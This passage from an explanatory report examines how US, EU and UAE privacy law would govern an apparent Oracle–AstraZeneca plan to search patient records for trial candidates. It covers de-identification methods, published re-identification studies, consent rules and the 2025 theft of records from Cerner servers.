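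Patients also don't know who would pay for access to their records. Oracle advertises "monetization" to hospitals as a benefit of joining its research network, but patients normally receive none of the money their records help to earn. Paying hospitals for each record searched would give them a reason to search more records than a trial needs.

### How de-identification works

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US federal law on medical privacy, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both in its guidance.

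Under the "Safe Harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, device serial numbers and full-face photographs. It keeps only the year from dates and puts everyone aged 90 or over into one group. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the American postcode) only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital must also not actually know that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

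With "Expert Determination", a person with statistical training decides what to change. The expert must find that the expected recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, even using other available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for that chance. The expert can delete risky values, replace them with broader ones, or alter them slightly. The table applies both methods to an invented record.

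| | Original record | Safe Harbor | One possible expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mary Jones | Removed | Removed |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1968 | 1968 | 1965–1969 |
| Home | ZIP code 46201, Indiana | 462 | Indiana |
| Started baxdrostat | 3 August 2026 | 2026 | 13 July 2026 |
| High potassium result | 24 August 2026 | 2026 | 3 August 2026 |

The Expert Determination version keeps the three-week gap between the first tablet and the high potassium result, which an analyst needs to judge whether the drug was responsible. The Safe Harbor version shows only that both happened in the same year. Oracle uses Expert Determination for its data platform, which is consistent with its practice of shifting dates by whole weeks.

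Once a hospital has de-identified its records by either method, HIPAA no longer covers them. The hospital can then share or sell them without asking patients, and patients have no right under HIPAA to withdraw theirs. HHS accepts that a small risk of identification remains, and notes that this risk changes as computers improve and more information becomes available, so some experts put an end date on their approval. Oracle publishes its collection in successive releases, so its expert has to consider whether someone could learn more by combining a new release with an old one.

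### How someone could identify a patient

Someone can put a name to a de-identified record only if the record is unique, a second source contains names, and some details appear in both. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code singles out more than half of US residents. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out only about 0.04%, or roughly 136,000 people in a population of 340 million. A series of blood pressure readings can also be unique to one person, but few outsiders have readings labeled with names to compare it with.

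Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University tested the method in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013). For $50 she bought a file of nearly all hospital stays in the state in 2011, without patients' names. She collected 81 newspaper stories from that year about people who had gone to hospital, often after a car crash or an assault. The stories gave details such as name, age, home town and date, and she found exactly one matching hospital record for 35 of the 81 people (43%). Anyone who made the same matches could have read about other diagnoses that the newspapers had not reported.

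Washington's file contained more detail than Safe Harbor allows, and almost anyone could buy it. In *Harder Than You Think* (2011), Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky tested about 15,000 records that did meet the HIPAA standard. They found 216 unique records and linked 28 of them to a commercial database of named people, but only two of those matches were correct. The two studies' match rates are not directly comparable, because Sweeney started with people whose hospital stays were already in the news. Even so, removing more detail clearly makes matching harder.

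The measured risk of identification also depends on who can access the data. HHS tells experts to assess the expected recipient, because a file that is safe in one setting can be unsafe in another. Oracle's customers work in private cloud areas, so an outsider cannot simply buy a copy and match it to news reports. AstraZeneca would also have little to gain from identifying patients and much to lose. But customers with permission can bring in their own data, which could supply the missing names or details. The contract would need to forbid attempts at identification, and Oracle would need to log queries to detect them.

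Linking datasets makes each record more useful for research but also more distinctive. Oracle joined its health records to insurance claims using what Issa and colleagues call patient-level tokens. Usually, each data holder creates these tokens by running the same one-way calculation on details such as name and date of birth. The same person gets the same token in both datasets, so an analyst can join the records without seeing the name.

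Rare diseases, which are on AstraZeneca's list, need particular care. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a state with three million residents has about 30 patients. Dividing them by sex and five-year age group leaves one patient or none in most groups. An expert might have to hide the state or combine age groups, which would make the data less useful for planning a trial.

Patient counts can also reveal information about an individual. Suppose 40 patients at a clinic meet a trial's criteria, and 39 remain after the sponsor adds "no HIV infection". Anyone who knows the HIV status of those 39 can work out that the other patient has the virus. Record networks can reduce this risk by rounding counts and withholding very small ones. AstraZeneca's promise not to receive identifying information would be stronger if the partners published the minimum count they will show.

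### Searching before consent in the United States

De-identified data are enough to count potential trial patients, but inviting them requires records that identify them. HIPAA lets hospital staff search these records before patients consent, under a provision for work "preparatory to research". According to HHS guidance, the researcher must state, orally or in writing, that the search is only to prepare a study, that the information is necessary, and that no identifiable information will leave the hospital.

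A researcher on the hospital's staff may use this provision to find patients suitable for a trial and contact them, as HHS confirms in a separate answer, but an outside researcher may not use it to contact anyone. A hospital nurse could therefore run the software on 100,000 files and phone the patients it flags, but an AstraZeneca employee or a hired recruitment company could not. Doctors may discuss a trial with their own patients without special permission.

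UW–Madison's research ethics committee advises in *Preparatory to Research Activities* that even some doctors who treat patients at the university's hospital count as outsiders for research. It says these doctors should ask the committee for permission before using records to recruit for studies.

HHS accepts that an outside researcher may sometimes view records over a secure connection without "removing" them from the hospital. But printing, copying, saving or scraping the information counts as removal, as Kirchner explains on the legal website JD Supra. An outside researcher who ran a language model on their own servers would probably break the rule against removing records, because the model has to receive the notes to process them. Oracle could process the notes as the hospital's contractor, or "business associate" under HIPAA, but only for purposes their contract allows.

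An outside recruiter can ask an ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, for a partial waiver. The committee has to find that:

- the use of the records poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers, destroy them as early as possible and prevent their reuse
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the identifiable information

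A partial waiver covers only finding and contacting patients. To join a trial, a patient must still give informed consent and normally signs a HIPAA authorisation, which lets the study use their health information. Hospitals may combine the two in one form.

A sponsor that needs more detail than de-identified records contain can ask for a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep exact dates and ZIP codes. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients, so it suits studying drug safety better than finding participants.

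Under HIPAA, patients can ask which outsiders have received their records over the past six years. If a study involved at least 50 people, the hospital may answer with a list of all the studies that might have received the patient's information. The right doesn't cover searches by the hospital's own staff, so a patient may not learn from the list that trial software had searched their file. HIPAA also doesn't give patients a right to opt out of these searches, though some hospitals let them.

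A hospital may legally sell de-identified records at any price. If it provides identifiable records for research without patients' authorisation, it may charge only a reasonable fee for preparing and sending them.

HHS's November 2026 change to its privacy rule mainly concerns patients' access to their own records. Hospitals will have 15 days to answer a request instead of 30, and access through portals and apps will be free. Hospitals must comply by 19 July 2027, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026). The government's description of the planned changes, quoted in DWT's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), did not mention research recruitment, so the rules on searching records for trial candidates are probably the same as before. Patients may find it easier to send their records to an app that looks for trials, but HIPAA generally does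 not protect the records once such an app has them.

Another federal rule limits where AstraZeneca could use Oracle's American records. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted transfers to China and five other countries of health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the data is de-identified. An American company that sells such data to a foreign buyer must include a contract clause forbidding the buyer from passing it on to those countries. AstraZeneca, a foreign buyer with research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, would need that clause in its contract unless it qualified for the rule's exemptions, which cover some clinical trial and drug safety work.

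### European data-protection law and the Health Data Space

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. These include explicit consent, medical care, and scientific research under national or EU law with suitable safeguards. A hospital also needs one of the regulation's general legal grounds for using personal data. EU law on clinical trials separately requires consent to join a trial.

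Data without names can still fall under the GDPR. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the records are still personal data for the hospital. They may not be personal data for a company that has no realistic way to identify anyone, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. Records that satisfy HIPAA's standard could therefore still fall under the GDPR, so AstraZeneca could not assume that a process approved in the United States would work in Europe.

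Countries also have their own rules on searching patient records before consent. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals use their own patients' records for research without consent but generally bars them from sharing identifiable data. In England, the team treating a patient can look for suitable trials, while outside researchers usually need consent or special approval to see confidential records. Patients in England can also opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, and about one in 20 has. A single European programme would therefore need different procedures at different hospitals.

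Oracle already processes data from the French National Health Data System for clients, generally private companies, which decide what to study. Its privacy policy includes a public notice about these studies. The GDPR permits a collective notice like this if telling each person would take disproportionate effort. This is weak notice, because few patients are likely to read an American software company's privacy policy.

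The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, will create a common way for researchers to access health records. It took effect on 26 March 2025, but most of its obligations start later.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The regulation begins to apply in general, and the European Commission must have adopted key technical rules |
| March 2029 | Research access begins for most kinds of data, including electronic health records |
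| March 2031 | Research access extends to remaining kinds, such as genetic data |

A drug company will apply to a national data access body and explain why it wants the data. If the body grants a permit, the company's analysts will work in a secure computing environment and take out only anonymous results. They may not try to identify anyone or use the data for marketing. The access body can charge fees related to its costs. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason and change their minds later, although countries may make exceptions to the opt-out for some important public purposes.

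This would suit AstraZeneca's plans to study trial criteria and drug safety. It would not provide a list of people to invite, so hospitals would still have to search their own files under the GDPR and national law. It also comes late for a project that starts in the next few months. Some countries already have similar systems. Finland's permit authority, Findata, has handled applications since 2020.

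### The law in the UAE

The first programme would come under the UAE's Federal Law No. 2 of 2019, which governs information technology in health care. The law requires health organisations to keep patient information confidential, but allows disclosure without consent for scientific and clinical research if the patient's identity stays hidden and researchers follow the applicable ethical rules. This exception suits counting patients with high blood pressure better than finding people to phone, which requires identifying them.

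The same law generally bans organisations from storing, processing or transferring health information outside the country. Breaking this rule can bring a fine of 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams, or about $136,000 to $191,000. A ministerial decision in 2021 added exceptions, including one for scientific research that follows UAE rules.

The law defines health information broadly, with no clear exemption for de-identified records. AstraZeneca's promise to use only de-identified data therefore doesn't settle whether those data could leave the country. The simplest solution would be to run the software in the UAE, where Oracle has data centres in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and send AstraZeneca only totals. The partners would also have to consider whether an Oracle engineer in Texas who views a record is transferring it abroad. A participant's trial results would eventually have to reach AstraZeneca in coded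 form, presumably under the research exception.

In addition, Abu Dhabi's Department of Health requires ethics committee approval for research on people and has standards for the privacy of patient data. Since 2018 it has also had a policy on AI in health care, which covers areas such as safety, transparency and privacy. The hypertension software would need to be checked against both the research and privacy rules and the AI policy, because it would advise doctors on treatment as well as find trial candidates.

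Searching Malaffi for trial patients raises a harder question than searching one hospital's files, because Malaffi exists for treatment and most of the people in it will never have visited the hospital running the trial. The health department could require each clinic to contact its own patients, which would be slower but would avoid calls from strangers.

| | United States | European Union | UAE |
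|---|---|---|---|
| Searching named records before consent | Hospital staff may search; outside recruiters usually need a waiver | Depends on national law | Needs ethics approval; the 2019 law's research exception requires hidden identities |
| Opting out | No right under HIPAA | Right to object, with exceptions; a specific opt-out from the Health Data Space | No specific right in the 2019 law |
| De-identified records | Outside HIPAA | May still be personal data | No clear exemption |

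### The theft of records from Cerner's old servers

In early 2025 an intruder stole patient records from servers that Oracle had acquired when it bought Cerner and had not yet moved to its own cloud. The intruder entered the servers some time after 22 January, using stolen customer login details. Oracle told hospitals that it discovered the theft around 20 February.

The stolen information varied by patient and could include names, Social Security numbers, diagnoses, medicines, test results and the names of doctors. Union Health, a hospital group in Indiana, reported that the theft affected about 263,000 people. Other hospitals also reported figures, but Oracle has not published a total. A person using the name "Andrew" demanded millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from hospitals in return for not publishing the data.

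Oracle drew criticism for its response. BleepingComputer, the technology news site that broke the story, reported that hospitals received letters without Oracle's letterhead. Oracle told the hospitals to decide whether the law required them to notify patients, and said it would not write to patients itself. It offered to pay for credit monitoring and for a company to send the letters to patients. HIPAA makes hospitals mainly responsible for notifying patients, unless a contract gives the task to someone else. But the hospitals depended on Oracle to find out whose data the intruder had taken, and some patients received letters only months later.

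The FBI investigated the theft and the extortion attempts, and patients sued Oracle. HHS had proposed stronger federal security rules in January 2025, before the theft became known. The rules would require encryption and a second proof of identity at login, which can stop an intruder who has only a password. DWT's lawyers report that HHS has delayed the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, and they expect the department to adopt only some of the proposals.

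The stolen files were ordinary patient records with names attached, so the theft is not evidence that someone could identify patients in Oracle's research collection. The files were also on old servers, and Oracle would presumably use newer cloud systems with AstraZeneca. But a stolen password can also open a new system if the login has no other protection. The hospitals could again struggle to find out whom to notify wherever Oracle holds identified records for them.

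A search for patients with hypertension would create new files that thieves might want, including lists of named patients who match a trial and perhaps copies of their notes for the language model to process. M42 could limit the damage from a theft by keeping these files inside its hospitals' systems and deleting them when recruitment ends. Its contract with Oracle could also set a deadline for identifying the people affected and name the organisation that must tell them.
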